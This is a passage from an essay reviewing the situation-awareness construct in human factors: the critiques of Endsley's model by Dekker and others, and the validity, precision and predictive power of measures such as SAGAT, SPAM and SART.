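In the same proceedings, Endsley describes the relation between awareness and performance as "a probabilistic link". Good awareness makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it, and poor awareness can be harmless. Endsley points out that a disoriented pilot is less likely to crash at high altitude than at low altitude, and that a fighter pilot who has lost track of an opponent may be fine if the opponent has also lost track of him.

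Endsley supports this with her own study of human error in aircraft accidents, in which 26.6 per cent of cases involved poor decisions by crews who seemed to have adequate awareness. So her categories did not attribute every error to poor awareness. But the study covered only accidents, and awareness was judged to have "appeared" adequate without a score taken beforehand. The same caution applies to Endsley's slides for the Royal Aeronautical Society, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* (2000), which list situation awareness as a major causal factor in 88 per cent of airline accidents associated with human error. A review of accidents cannot show how often crews with equally poor awareness landed safely.

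A probabilistic link makes the claim harder to refute. A single unaware driver who misses the van refutes "Drivers who don't know about the van always hit it", but no single run can refute "Drivers who don't know about the van are more likely to hit it". That is reasonable, just as one healthy ninety-year-old smoker doesn't refute "smoking raises the risk of lung cancer". But if nobody specifies how much more likely a collision is, a defender can attribute every exception to luck, whether an aware driver crashes or an unaware driver doesn't. If a whole study finds no difference, the defender can say the link was too weak to detect.

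Any prediction researchers make in advance therefore has to include a size. They might predict that low scorers will fail at least one and a half times as often as high scorers in this merging task, and say how many runs they need to test this. A hundred runs would be too few, because if the true failure rates were 20 and 40 per cent, an experiment with 50 runs in each group would reach the usual standard of statistical significance only about 60 per cent of the time. About 80 runs in each group would raise that to 80 per cent. Endsley's examples can also supply predictions. If disorientation turned out to be no more dangerous near the ground than high above it, that would count against her account of when awareness matters.

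### A test for the sentence

Four questions are enough to check any sentence of the form "the operator lost situation awareness".

1. What exactly did the operator not know? "She didn't know the van was there" is a claim that somebody can check. The word "lost" also implies that she had known it earlier. If a wall hid the van the whole time, she had no such knowledge to lose.
2. What evidence would remain if the accident report stopped just before the accident? A recording of the driver telling her passenger that the ramp was empty would count. The dent in the van would not.
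3. What evidence would have shown that she did know? If the speaker can't think of any, the sentence would have appeared in the report whatever she knew.
4. Would knowing have helped? If the van came into view half a second before the collision, she could have known all about it and still hit it.

A sentence that fails the second or third question is circular or empty as an explanation, though it may still be a fair guess. The investigator should then write that the driver did not brake for the van and that nobody knows why. A sentence that fails only the fourth question may accurately describe what the driver knew, but it doesn't give the cause of the collision.

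## Deciding what an awareness score stands for

Suppose a driver correctly answers seven of ten questions about the surrounding traffic just before a van merges. On a representational reading, her score reflects how much she knew about the traffic before anyone asked, and a driver who scores nine knew more. On an operational reading, "situation awareness" is just a name for the result the procedure produced. The score is then judged only by how useful it is, for example in predicting which drivers will hit the van.

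The two readings differ on what would make the score wrong. If the driver worked out some answers only after hearing the questions, her score of seven overstates what she knew under the representational reading. Someone who takes the operational reading doesn't need to correct the score, only to check whether such scores still predict collisions.

### De Winter's proposal

*Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (2014), by Joost de Winter, offers the operational reading as a way to settle the dispute between Dekker's side and Parasuraman's. De Winter compares their dispute with an older one about loudness.

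Between 1932 and 1940 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science considered whether anyone could measure sensations. One of its targets was a loudness scale by the Harvard psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens. The physicist Norman Campbell, an influential member, thought that measuring something depended on being able to add amounts of it. Two one-kilogram weights on one side of a balance match a two-kilogram weight on the other, but nobody had explained what it would mean to add two sensations. Campbell held that until somebody did, a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of a sound was meaningless.

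Stevens replied in 1946 by defining measurement more broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. He then sorted scales by what we can infer from their numbers. Football shirt numbers only distinguish the players, ranks also give an order, degrees Celsius also have equal steps, and metres also have a true zero. By his rules, taking an average requires at least equal steps, which awareness scores may not have, since a correct answer about the van is worth more than one about a parked car. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues found that awareness scores fell by about 20 per cent under high workload, but this doesn't establish that people knew 20 per cent less.

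Many statisticians thought Stevens's rules too strict. In 1953 Frederic Lord mocked the rules with a story about a professor who sells football jersey numbers from a vending machine. A statistician breaks the rules by averaging the numbers. The averages show that somebody has tampered with the machine, although they don't measure how good the players are. Average awareness scores could similarly show that two displays differ without showing how much anybody knows.

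The statistician David Hand later suggested that measurements lie on a continuum. At the representational end, numbers represent relations between things, so the heavier of two rocks gets the larger number. At the operational end, the procedure defines the attribute as well as measuring it. A quality-of-life questionnaire belongs near this end, since no fact about the world determines how much weight pain should get relative to loneliness. Its total score might still help a doctor predict the risk of suicide. De Winter also puts situation awareness and workload near the operational end, where constructs "do not reflect an empirical reality, but they aim to predict".

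A researcher could then claim that drivers who score below five hit the van twice as often, without claiming that a mental state called situation awareness exists. The folk-model complaint would be much weaker, because the researcher would no longer be offering an explanation.

But the main weakness of the operational reading is that a score that is only a forecast cannot explain why the driver hit the van, even if somebody recorded it beforehand. A falling barometer likewise forecasts a storm without causing it. The operational reader also cannot treat different procedures as measures of one thing. SAGAT freezes a simulation and hides the displays before asking questions, SPAM times answers while the task runs, and SART has operators rate themselves. If the procedure defines the attribute, these are three attributes with one name. Some published definitions also have no measurement method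 attached, as Patrick Millot (2015) points out in a fairly sympathetic review of the construct, so an operational reader would have to say that they don't yet define anything.

De Winter doesn't think researchers have met the standard he sets. He counted how often documents mentioned the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate their own workload, and 21 rival questionnaires. Use of the TLX had grown rapidly, while use of many rivals had declined. He found no sign that this was because researchers had kept improving the TLX, and some problems, such as inconsistent labels on the rating scales, had persisted since 1986. He thinks the TLX became popular mostly because it was already popular. That is a serious problem for an operational reader, who can justify a measure only by how well it predicts.

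De Winter's detailed evidence is about workload, which the TLX's developers wrote has no objective standard. A question such as "Is there a vehicle on the ramp?" does have one, because the answer can be checked against the actual situation, although a right answer may be a guess. The total score is much more like a quality-of-life score, since somebody chose the ten questions and decided that each was worth one point. It therefore seems reasonable to read single answers representationally, once researchers have dealt with guessing, and to read totals more operationally. His proposal is too sweeping if it covers both.

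### Dekker's reply and the problem of misuse

In 2015, Dekker called the operational reading, in which researchers may say that situation awareness is only a useful number, "an ethical cop-out". He thinks hardly anyone uses it that way. Researchers count losses of awareness and treat them as causes of incidents, and investigators and courts have treated them as real failings in the people involved. In his view, the people who supplied the concept share responsibility for this.

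He illustrates the danger with an invented cross-examination. A lawyer gets a doctor to agree that accurate situation awareness is integral to optimal performance, because a leading journal in her field has published that claim. The lawyer ends the questioning once the doctor admits she did not know that a combination of drugs had caused problems for her patient 18 years earlier, in another state.

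The lawyer's argument is bad on either reading. Nobody tested the doctor during the treatment, so an operational reader has no score to discuss. A representational reader can agree that she didn't know about the old reaction, but this doesn't show that she could have known or that a competent doctor would have. Dekker could fairly respond that jurors don't know measurement theory, so the argument may still persuade them.

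Misuse of this kind usually shouldn't count against the construct's validity. An employer who fires somebody over one high blood-pressure reading has misused the reading, but the cuff still measures blood pressure. Samuel Messick, the psychologist who did most to bring the consequences of testing into the theory of validity, sensibly held that harm counts against a test when it comes from a flaw in the test, such as leaving out part of what it should measure or measuring something irrelevant.

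By that standard Dekker is partly right. The lawyer can add the 18-year-old reaction to the list of things the doctor should have known because the general definition of situation awareness contains no such list. This flaw in the concept makes verdicts reached after the event unreliable, but it doesn't affect a quiz whose questions a researcher fixed in advance.

Dekker's criticism is also fair when a researcher tells critics that the score is just a predictor and then writes that poor awareness causes accidents. The causal claim goes beyond the operational reading, and the researcher can defend it only with evidence that the score reflects what people knew.

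### Is the mind a mirror?

Roel van Winsen and Dekker took the earlier complaint about objectivism further in a March 2015 special issue on situation awareness. They argue that Endsley's 1995 model rests on a seventeenth-century view, which they associate with Descartes and Newton, that the mind is separate from the world and knows it by holding an accurate copy. In their view, it makes sense to call awareness "complete" or "accurate" only if one accepts this view of the mind. They also complain that the model reduces the environment to little more than an arrow pointing at a box marked "situation awareness", when people's surroundings and tools are part of how they think.

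Flach makes a related argument in the same issue by contrasting two theories of signs. In the two-part theory, which he traces to the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, a sign joins a word to an idea, and both are in the mind. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's three-part theory adds the thing the sign is about. Flach prefers Peirce's version because it directs attention to what a situation demands of the person in it. For example, a four-second gap in traffic means "go" to a sports car driver and "wait" to the driver of a loaded lorry. A researcher who describes only how each driver pictures the gap will miss that difference.

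Flach's article in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* also draws on Edwin Hutchins, who asked how a cockpit remembers its speeds rather than how a pilot does. Before landing, a crew can set markers around the airspeed dial at the speeds where they will need to act. Then the pilot only has to notice when the needle reaches a marker. If a researcher hid the dial and asked for the numbers, the pilot might do badly, even though the pilot and the dial together were working well.

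This is a good objection to careless questions. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues develop it in *State-of-Science*, pointing out that experts tend to have more economical mental pictures than novices, and that several different pictures might each support excellent performance. An experienced driver may notice only that she can't move over, and be unable to describe the lorry blocking her. If experts regularly drove better than novices but scored worse on the quiz, the obvious conclusion would be that the quiz asked about the wrong things. Researchers can check whether this happens without settling any philosophical dispute about Descartes.

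The charge that the model separates mind from matter is less persuasive. To mark a driver's answer about the van's position as right or wrong, a researcher has to assume that the van has a position, but not that the driver's mind is made of something different from the van. One physical thing can correspond to another, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer corresponds to the temperature of the room.

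Studying the pilot and the cockpit as one system is often useful, but it can't replace studying what the pilot knows. If the airspeed dial fails, whether the pilot can cope depends on how much he knew himself and how much was only on the dial. A researcher who refuses to separate the two can't find out whether he can cope.

### What Endsley and Wickens say

Van Winsen, Dekker and Flach were commenting on Endsley's *Situation awareness misconceptions and misunderstandings* (2015), in which she tried to answer many of her critics. The article lists seven fallacies about her model, four of which affect what a score can mean.

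Endsley says that perception, comprehension and projection don't always come in that order. A driver who knows the road may expect a van on the ramp before she sees one, so a tester shouldn't dismiss a correct prediction as a guess just because the driver missed a detail. Endsley also rejects the claim that the model is static, pointing to its feedback loop, in which people act on the environment and gather new information. Because awareness keeps changing, a single score describes it at only one moment.

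She also denies that awareness is confined to working memory. Experienced people draw on long-term memory too. If they didn't, a quiz given with the displays hidden might test only how much someone can hold in mind for a minute.

The remaining fallacy is the claim that Endsley's model is strictly "in the head". She accepts that people rely on displays and leave themselves reminders, but she calls these sources of awareness rather than awareness itself. If the van is on a screen that the driver hasn't looked at, the driver doesn't know about the van. Van Winsen and Dekker say this makes the definition increasingly circular, but it seems strict rather than circular, and it keeps clear whose knowledge a score is about. The definition doesn't show that the individual is the best thing to study, however. Correcting misreadings of the model also can't show that a particular score reflects what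 people know. That requires evidence about the measure.

Endsley also replied to Dekker directly. In Carsten and Vanderhaegen's summary, she argues that situation awareness is a valid and distinct construct that helps designers find what to improve, and that using it doesn't imply blaming the operator. Logically, she is right about blame, because "she didn't know the van was there" is as compatible with a badly designed ramp as with a careless driver. In *Human factors and ergonomics*, Endsley and Sasangohar (2025) still reject the folk-model critique, saying that Parasuraman and his co-authors "thoroughly debunked" it in 2008. That overstates what the 2008 reply achieved.

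Christopher Wickens, one of those co-authors, also wrote a commentary for the special issue. He strongly endorses the construct's usefulness in applications and agrees with Endsley about the fallacies. Practical usefulness is what an operational reader asks for, but it supports a representational reading less strongly, because a theory can be useful even if the things it describes do not exist. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, used nonexistent circles to predict the positions of the planets quite well.

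Wickens also singles out projection as important and difficult. Projection is particularly awkward for a representational reader, who needs a fact for the driver's answer to match. The researcher can partly avoid this problem by asking where the van will be if nobody changes speed.

### Using the score

Suppose drivers average 6 out of 10 on a quiz with one display and 7.5 with another. An operational reader can say that the second display produces higher scores on this quiz, but has to show that higher scores are associated with a useful outcome, such as fewer collisions. She should also check that the new display doesn't show drivers the quiz answers. A representational reader who says that the second display helps drivers know more has to show that they knew it while driving, before the questions prompted them. Other measures of what they knew should give similar results.

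Both kinds of reader need to name the procedure used to measure awareness, but equipment buyers often don't. According to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), systems under test are commonly required to maintain or improve awareness, yet testers have no single standard way to measure it. For a reader who defines awareness by how it is measured, such a requirement has no definite content until somebody specifies the test.

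Using awareness scores to select staff is easier to justify on the operational reading. If scores in a simulator predict how well trainee controllers do two years later, an employer can use them without knowing why they predict performance. However, the evidence covers only that test and similar applicants, and a new version of the test would need new evidence. On the representational reading, an employer who wants to say that the chosen applicants "have good situation awareness" needs more evidence. Endsley's definition describes what someone knows at a particular moment, so one good score doesn't show a lasting ability. The employer would have to test applicants in several situations and show that the same people keep doing well.

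The operational reading is least helpful for judging one person. In the invented simulator example, most low-scoring runs ended safely, so a low score would put a driver in a riskier group without showing why she crashed. If nobody tested her, an operational reader has no score and should say nothing about her awareness.

A representational reader can conclude more, but only with evidence about the particular fact that mattered, which a total score doesn't give. Whether she should have known about the van is a separate question that depends on her training, her duties and what she could see. The US Federal Aviation Administration's test standards for pilots show how an examiner can fairly judge what someone should know. In the 2011 version, an applicant had to be able to state the current situation at any time during the flight, including the weather, terrain, traffic and fuel. The applicant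 could read that list before taking off, and the examiner could check each answer on the spot.

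## Choosing a measure and checking that it works

Once researchers have decided what an awareness score should represent, they have to choose a tool to produce it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of reviews in the journal *Human Factors*, counted 38 tools across 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. The tools include questions for operators, self-ratings, ratings by experts, and recordings of signals from the body. For most of the 38, there is little evidence that the scores are consistent or that they reflect awareness.

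### Freezing the task

SAGAT has the most evidence behind it, and the review of reviews recommends it as current best practice. Endsley's instructions, in Garland and Endsley's proceedings, would work out roughly like this for the driver approaching the entry ramp:

1. The researcher asks experienced drivers what their goals are, what they have to decide and which facts each decision depends on, such as the van's speed.
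2. She turns these facts into questions with checkable answers, at all three of Endsley's levels. "Where is the nearest vehicle on the ramp?" tests perception, and "Which of you will reach the end of the ramp first if nobody changes speed?" tests projection.
3. The driver practises on three to five freezes, so that she isn't learning the procedure during the test.
4. In the test itself the simulator freezes at random moments, though not in the first three to five minutes, and the screens go blank. The driver answers a random selection of the questions and guesses if she is unsure.
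5. The researcher marks the answers against the simulator's record of the ground truth, allowing some tolerance (within 10 mph for a speed, say). Where the simulator has no record, an expert who can see everything supplies the right answer. A question the driver skips counts as wrong.

The drive then resumes, usually within two minutes.

Timing the freezes and selecting the questions at random makes it harder for drivers to prepare for the test. If every freeze came just before a merge, drivers would learn to look at the ramp when a merge was due. If every question were about the ramp, they would watch it at the expense of their mirrors, and a researcher could mistake this shift of attention for better awareness.

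The freezes might change how people do the task. Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated missions against four computer-controlled enemies. The pilots knew there would be no freeze in a third of the missions, expected one that never came in another third, and expected one and got it in the rest. The number of enemies they shot down and the number of times they were shot down did not differ significantly between these conditions. Six pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect, but later studies had similar results. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, none of 11 studies that tested whether SAGAT harmed performance or workload found that it did.

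These tests don't show that the freezes leave awareness itself unchanged. Sarter and Woods objected in 1995 that a question can prompt someone to recall a fact she wasn't using, or show her that the fact is important. A driver who was just asked where the van was may pay more attention to vans for the rest of the session. The review of reviews treats this as an open question.

SAGAT also measures awareness only when the simulation is frozen, so a driver who lost track of the van and found it again between two freezes would look the same as one who had watched it throughout. It can't be used on a real motorway because the traffic can't be frozen.

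Researchers have adapted the method to other work. Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø describe a version for nuclear control rooms in Garland and Endsley's proceedings. It has 105 questions, three for each of 35 plant readings, such as the water level in a tank. These compare the current reading with the recent past, with normal and with the next few minutes. Operators answer 12 of the questions at each freeze, typically by choosing "increase", "same" or "decrease". A licensed crew scored better than research staff without licences, which is reassuring, but a test of general plant knowledge would show the same result.

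### Asking while the task runs

SPAM asks questions without freezing the task. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) used a version of it with air traffic controllers in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*. The controller's phone rang, and an experimenter asked a question such as which of two aircraft was lower. The radar display stayed on, so controllers could look up most answers and were scored mainly on how quickly they replied.

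The reasoning behind SPAM is that an operator who knows the answer replies at once, one who knows where to find it takes a little longer, and one who has lost track takes longest. Unlike SAGAT, SPAM gives credit for knowing where to look. Controllers do surprisingly badly when researchers hide the display and ask for information that is normally on it. They may have poor awareness or, like the pilot with markers around his airspeed dial, they may just not memorise what they can read.

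But a reply time also depends on how fast someone reads, talks and decides, and on how busy they are. SPAM lets operators put off a question until they have time for it, and the controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up the phone and about four more to answer. Because of this delay, the researcher may never sample the busiest moments, when awareness is most likely to suffer. A question about the van could also alert the driver to it while she can still brake, which would spoil any comparison between her answer and how she drives afterwards.

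SPAM seems to interfere with the task more than SAGAT does, although its inventors meant it to interfere less. SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in six of the 15 studies that *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports on this point. Its main advantage is that it can work when the task can't be frozen.

### Asking operators to rate themselves

SART takes much less work to use. After the task, or during a pause, operators rate the demands on their attention (demand), how much attention they had to spare (supply) and how well they understood the situation (understanding). The score is usually calculated as understanding − (demand − supply).

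Suppose a driver rates her understanding at 5 out of 7, demand at 6 and supply at 4. Her SART score is 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. On an emptier road, she gives the same ratings for understanding and supply but rates demand at only 2, so her score rises to 5 − (2 − 4) = 7. She gets a higher awareness score because the drive is easier, even though she reports the same understanding. This helps explain why SART scores often correlate with workload ratings.

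A more basic flaw of self-rating is that people can't report what they don't know they missed. A driver who never saw the van has no reason to mark herself down for it. If she rates herself after the drive, the outcome can also affect her rating, because a drive that ended well feels like one she understood. None of the 14 reviews reported evidence that SART gives consistent scores.

Researchers still use SART partly because it can be used where SAGAT can't. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) explains that freezing the task, as SAGAT requires, is impractical in very short trials. The same paper cites a direct comparison in which SAGAT scores reflected how accurate people's knowledge was, while SART scores were closer to how confident they felt.

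Confidence is worth measuring, as long as researchers call it confidence. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)* (Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that measures knowledge and confidence separately. People judge whether statements about the situation are true or false and say how sure they are. The method gives separate scores for their knowledge, how good they think that knowledge is, and their bias, meaning their general readiness to accept statements as true.

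The bias score is useful because the percentage of correct answers can hide bias. Suppose half the statements are true. A driver who accepts them all and a driver who rejects them all would both score 50 per cent and be rated equally aware, though they make opposite mistakes. The first would believe a false report that the lane beside her was clear, and the second would ignore a true report that a van was coming.

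### Watching people, and wiring them up

Observer ratings are most common in health care, where a trained expert watches a surgeon or an anaesthetist and scores behaviour that suggests awareness, such as checking a monitor or telling a colleague about a change. This disturbs the work very little. But an observer can't tell whether someone who is quiet understands the situation, and experts often disagree. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that in several of these rating systems, the scores for awareness were less consistent than those for other skills.

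Sensors appeal to researchers because they could provide a continuous record without asking any questions. An eye tracker shows where someone looks, which is at best evidence of perception. Researchers hope to assess comprehension and projection with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity at the scalp, or functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to track changes in the brain's blood oxygen.

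Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, tried both. Participants worked on a computer task with several parts at three levels of difficulty, and for some of the time they only monitored while automation did the work. The researchers measured awareness with SAGAT and workload with a questionnaire. They had EEG recordings from 29 people and fNIRS recordings from 24, including 18 people with both.

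An EEG index of engagement predicted SAGAT scores after the researchers controlled for workload, difficulty, performance and differences between people. This is better evidence than a simple correlation, because a signal that only tracked workload should have stopped predicting the scores. The fNIRS signal did not correlate with awareness. People scored about half as high on SAGAT when they monitored automation as when they did the task themselves, and the researchers could tell the two conditions apart from EEG 76 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than the first result, because a brain signal could differ between doing a task and watching it without reflecting what people knew.

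The fNIRS result also conflicts with earlier work by largely the same team. In *EEG and fNIRS are associated with situation awareness (hazard) prediction*, Festa, Bracken and colleagues (2024) found that blood oxygen in a driving task was associated with how accurately people answered questions about what would happen next. Both results may be right, since the tasks and questions differed. If so, a signal that works for one task can't be assumed to work for another.

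It may not work for another person either. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Generalizing Predictive Models of Situation Awareness to Unseen Participants*, trained models to predict the awareness scores of 31 people from their behaviour, physiology and thinking. When the training data included the person being predicted, the standardized error was 0.74 for perception, 0.76 for comprehension and 0.69 for projection. For people not in the training data, the errors rose to 1.01, 1.06 and 0.92. If those figures are in standard deviations, guessing the average score for everybody would do slightly better than the models did for new people, with an error of about 0.8. Background information about the operators improved the predictions.

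Sorting people into "high" and "low" situation awareness is an easier problem. Shen, Clark and colleagues (2026) did this for perception and comprehension by combining six sensors in *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors*. For projection, their model did not do significantly better than giving the same answer every time. Hamann (2026) warns in *Windows into the mind*, based on research on pilots, that valid and reliable EEG and fNIRS readings may be harder to get than they seem.

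All these models learn to predict answers to somebody's questions. If the questions were badly chosen, a perfect sensor would reproduce the mistake.

### How often a measure finds what it should

The largest comparison of question-based measures is Endsley's own 2021 review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, which covered 243 studies. It reported a "sensitivity" of 94 per cent for SAGAT, 64 per cent for SPAM, and 73 per cent for other real-time probes, in which researchers ask questions during the task without following SPAM's exact procedure.

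Sensitivity here is the percentage of studies in which the measure showed a difference in awareness that was expected from theory, for example between an old display and a better one. SAGAT's 94 per cent therefore doesn't mean that it is right about 94 operators in every 100.

The 94 per cent comes from 64 studies that used SAGAT as Endsley intended, with real freezes, separate analysis of each level or question, and enough participants. Across all 152 SAGAT studies, the figure was 85.5 per cent. It is fair to judge a method by its proper use, but leaving out small studies would raise the success rate of almost any measure. The 85.5 per cent may therefore be the better figure to compare with SPAM's 64 per cent, though it still puts SAGAT well ahead.

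This success rate is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate. A smoke detector that sounds at 94 per cent of fires is no use if it also sounds every time someone makes toast. To show that SAGAT responds specifically to awareness, researchers would need many cases in which scores stayed level when workload or difficulty changed but awareness should not have. There is probably some publication bias too, because studies in which a new display made no difference are harder to publish.

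Endsley invented SAGAT, and *Measuring Situation Awareness* notes that its evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from two reviews by Endsley. The reviewed studies come from many different teams, which reduces the concern about bias. But Endsley still had to decide which studies used the method properly and which differences theory predicted, so it would be better if someone without a stake in the answer repeated the reviews.

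### Four measures on the same controllers

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because the people and tasks differ as well as the measures. Durso and colleagues partly avoided this problem in a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by trying four measures on the same 12 air traffic control instructors, who had 18.8 years' experience on average. Each instructor handled five half-hour traffic simulations. The researchers used SART, SAGAT and SPAM in one simulation each, and varied which measure went with which simulation. SAGAT and SPAM used the same six questions for a given simulation, three about the present and three about the future.

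The other two simulations contained planted errors, such as a pilot reading back an instruction wrongly or a colleague entering the wrong route. The instructors caught 50 per cent of these errors when working alone and 54 per cent with a partner. Those who caught more errors alone did not tend to catch more with a partner (correlation −0.18).

Durso and colleagues reasoned that if awareness is one thing, a good measure of it should predict who catches errors. None of the three methods predicted how many errors the instructors caught alone. SART also failed to predict how many they caught with a partner, but instructors who answered more of SAGAT's questions about the present caught more of these errors, as did those who took longer to pick up the phone in SPAM. The researchers suggest that people absorbed in the current traffic are reluctant to turn away from it. That is plausible, but if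 instructors who picked up faster had caught more errors, it would have been just as easy to say that alert people answer quickly.

Scores on SAGAT's questions about the present and its questions about the future also correlated at only 0.35. Instructors who scored higher on the future questions left fewer control actions undone at the end of the simulation, while those who scored higher on the present questions left more. The four who did well only on the present questions left an average of 24 actions undone, and the two who did well only on the future questions left an average of eight. If this pattern is real, adding the two scores together could cancel out the information a researcher wants, and two tests with different mixes of questions could rank the same controllers in opposite orders.

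The finding may not be real, because with 12 people a correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. The researchers also used a statistical procedure to choose among several possible predictors, with a lenient threshold for keeping them. In a group this small, that procedure will often pick up chance patterns. The study supports reporting present and future answers separately, but its evidence is too weak to justify telling controllers to think less about the present.

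### When measures with the same name disagree

Most of the studies that *Measuring Situation Awareness* covers found no significant correlation between SART and the question-based measures. Eye tracking does somewhat better. Four of ten studies that compared it with SAGAT or a variant found that at least one eye measure correlated with the scores. But eye trackers produce many measures (how long people look, how often, how far the eye jumps), and if researchers test enough of them, one will correlate with the scores by chance.

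One explanation is that the construct is flawed, and that "situation awareness" is a label for several unrelated things. Endsley's explanation is that SART is flawed, because it measures confidence and workload. Her explanation has good support. In one study that recorded accuracy and confidence separately, SART scores rose as people's confidence rose but fell as their accuracy rose, which is strong evidence against using SART to find out what people know.

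SAGAT is also preferable in principle here because researchers can check its answers against the ground truth, which they can't do with a self-rating. For anyone who accepts Endsley's definition, a self-rating that disagrees with checked answers is a bad measure of knowledge.

The disagreement between SART and SAGAT is therefore weaker evidence against the construct than it first seems, but it is a more serious problem for the literature. A finding that a new display "improved situation awareness" can mean either that operators knew more or that they felt more confident in what they knew. That confidence could be dangerous if they didn't know more. Reviews that pool the two kinds of result are averaging measures of different things.

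Disagreement between SAGAT and SPAM would be harder for a defender to explain away, since both are supposed to measure what an operator knows about the same facts. The FAA study couldn't settle whether they disagree, because no instructor answered the same question both ways and each method had only six questions. A proper test would need many more people and questions, and a way to tell whether a slow answer came from ignorance or from being busy.

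### Who decides what the operator should know

SAGAT marking is objective in the sense that any two people with the simulator's record would mark an answer the same way. But the choice of questions is not objective, which Dekker, Hummerdal and Smith criticized as normativism, and different questions can produce very different scores.

Suppose a driver knows everything about the vehicles ahead of her and almost nothing about those behind. A researcher who thinks motorway driving depends mostly on what lies ahead asks her eight questions about the front and two about the rear, and she scores 80 per cent. Another researcher, who has studied lane changes, asks five of each, and she scores 50 per cent. Both have marked her answers correctly. The scores differ because the researchers disagree about what driving requires, but their readers will see only the scores.

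In the FAA study, one expert helped to write the questions, choose when to ask them and pick the wrong answers to offer, and he judged that all the questions concerned important information. The same expert also rated how well the instructors controlled traffic and counted the actions they had left undone. If he had a particular view of what good controllers attend to, instructors who shared it could have done well on both his questions and his ratings. The scores and ratings would then have agreed for a reason unrelated to awareness.

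Task analysis is supposed to limit this freedom by deriving the questions from the operator's goals. It helps because researchers must at least say which decision each fact supports. But according to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, the published instructions are largely conceptual and leave a lot unclear, so two careful teams could derive different questions from the same job.

Some precautions take little effort. Several experts can draw up lists independently, and the researcher can report how closely they agree. People who will later judge performance should not help draw up the lists. The researcher should separately score questions about facts that nobody could have known, such as the presence of a van behind a wall. Above all, researchers should publish their questions, as the review of reviews recommends, and give results for each one. A reader who thinks that the lorry's position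 matters more than its speed can then look at the results for position.

This still requires judgment, but it lets readers argue about that judgment, as people do about a school syllabus. If the questions are secret, readers have to take it on trust.

### How much one person's score can tell

Even with the right questions, there are usually too few of them to say much about one person. Suppose a driver answers 21 of 30 correctly, or 70 per cent. If we treat the 30 as a random sample of all the similar questions the researcher could have asked, the standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 30, or about 0.084. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the share of all those questions she would answer correctly could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 54 to 86 per cent.

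A second driver who gets 24 right scores 80 per cent, but the interval for the difference between the two drivers runs from about 12 points in the first driver's favour to 32 in the second's. Estimating one driver's score to within 5 points either way would take around 320 questions, or 27 freezes at 12 questions each.

Guessing makes the estimate less precise. If every question has two possible answers, a driver who knows nothing will still get about half of them right. If a driver either knows an answer or guesses blindly, a score of 70 per cent means she knew about 40 per cent of the answers, with an interval from about 7 to 73 per cent.

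Researchers using SAGAT are usually advised to score the three levels separately, because a total hides which level is weak. But separate scores are less precise. With 30 questions, each level gets only ten, and seven right out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 40 to 89 per cent. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) acknowledges this kind of problem in its own experiment, which had only six two-choice questions per level in each trial. Someone guessing at random would get at least four of the six right about a third of the time. The researchers kept the number down because a longer quiz would have given people more time to forget.

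There is little evidence on whether people get similar scores when tested again. Endsley cites high consistency for SAGAT across two sets of trials, but only four people were tested. In a study of nursing students, a standard index of how closely answers to the different questions are related ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. A low value is a reason not to treat the total score as a measure of a single quantity. It doesn't rule out using the test, since knowing about the van may have little to do with knowing about the fuel gauge.

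These problems are smaller when the aim is to compare displays. Endsley recommends 30 to 60 answers to each question for each design, pooled across operators. If 20 drivers answer 30 questions each, the interval around an average of 70 per cent narrows to about 4 points either way, or somewhat more because drivers differ. SAGAT can therefore compare two displays fairly precisely, but it provides very little evidence about whether a particular driver is fit to use either. The same limitation affects any pass mark for people who oversee AI systems.

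## Testing whether awareness scores predict performance

Even an imprecise awareness score is useful if people who score higher tend to do the job better. Researchers have looked for this relation in dozens of studies, and both sides of the dispute now accept that it exists but disagree about its size. Two reviews of largely the same papers reported average correlations of 0.46 and 0.29. The averages differ mainly because one review left out results that were not statistically significant.

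### Two averages from the same papers

The higher figure comes from Endsley's 2021 review, which compared SAGAT with SPAM. She found the two equally good at predicting performance, although SAGAT was better at detecting expected differences in awareness. She gave a paper a score of 1 if any of its awareness scores had a significant positive correlation with any measure of performance, even if none of its other correlations was significant. A correlation counts as significant when one at least that high would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time if awareness and performance were unrelated. A paper whose best result was marginal, with a probability between 5 and 10 per cent, scored a half, and any other paper scored 0. By this method, 89 per cent of the studies showed that awareness predicts performance.

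Endsley then averaged only the correlations that were at least marginally significant. The averages were 0.46 for SAGAT, 0.41 for SPAM and 0.53 for questions asked at the end of a trial. Endsley and Sasangohar give the overall figure as 0.46 and attribute it to a meta-analysis of 243 studies. The 243 include studies of other questions, such as whether a measure can detect a better display. The review lists 46 published papers as evidence on prediction.

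Endsley left results out because some kinds of awareness have nothing to do with some kinds of performance. Knowing what is in the rear-view mirror won't help a driver judge the gap to the car in front, so there is no reason to expect the two to correlate. Most studies also measure only a few kinds of performance and may miss the one that a given piece of knowledge would improve.

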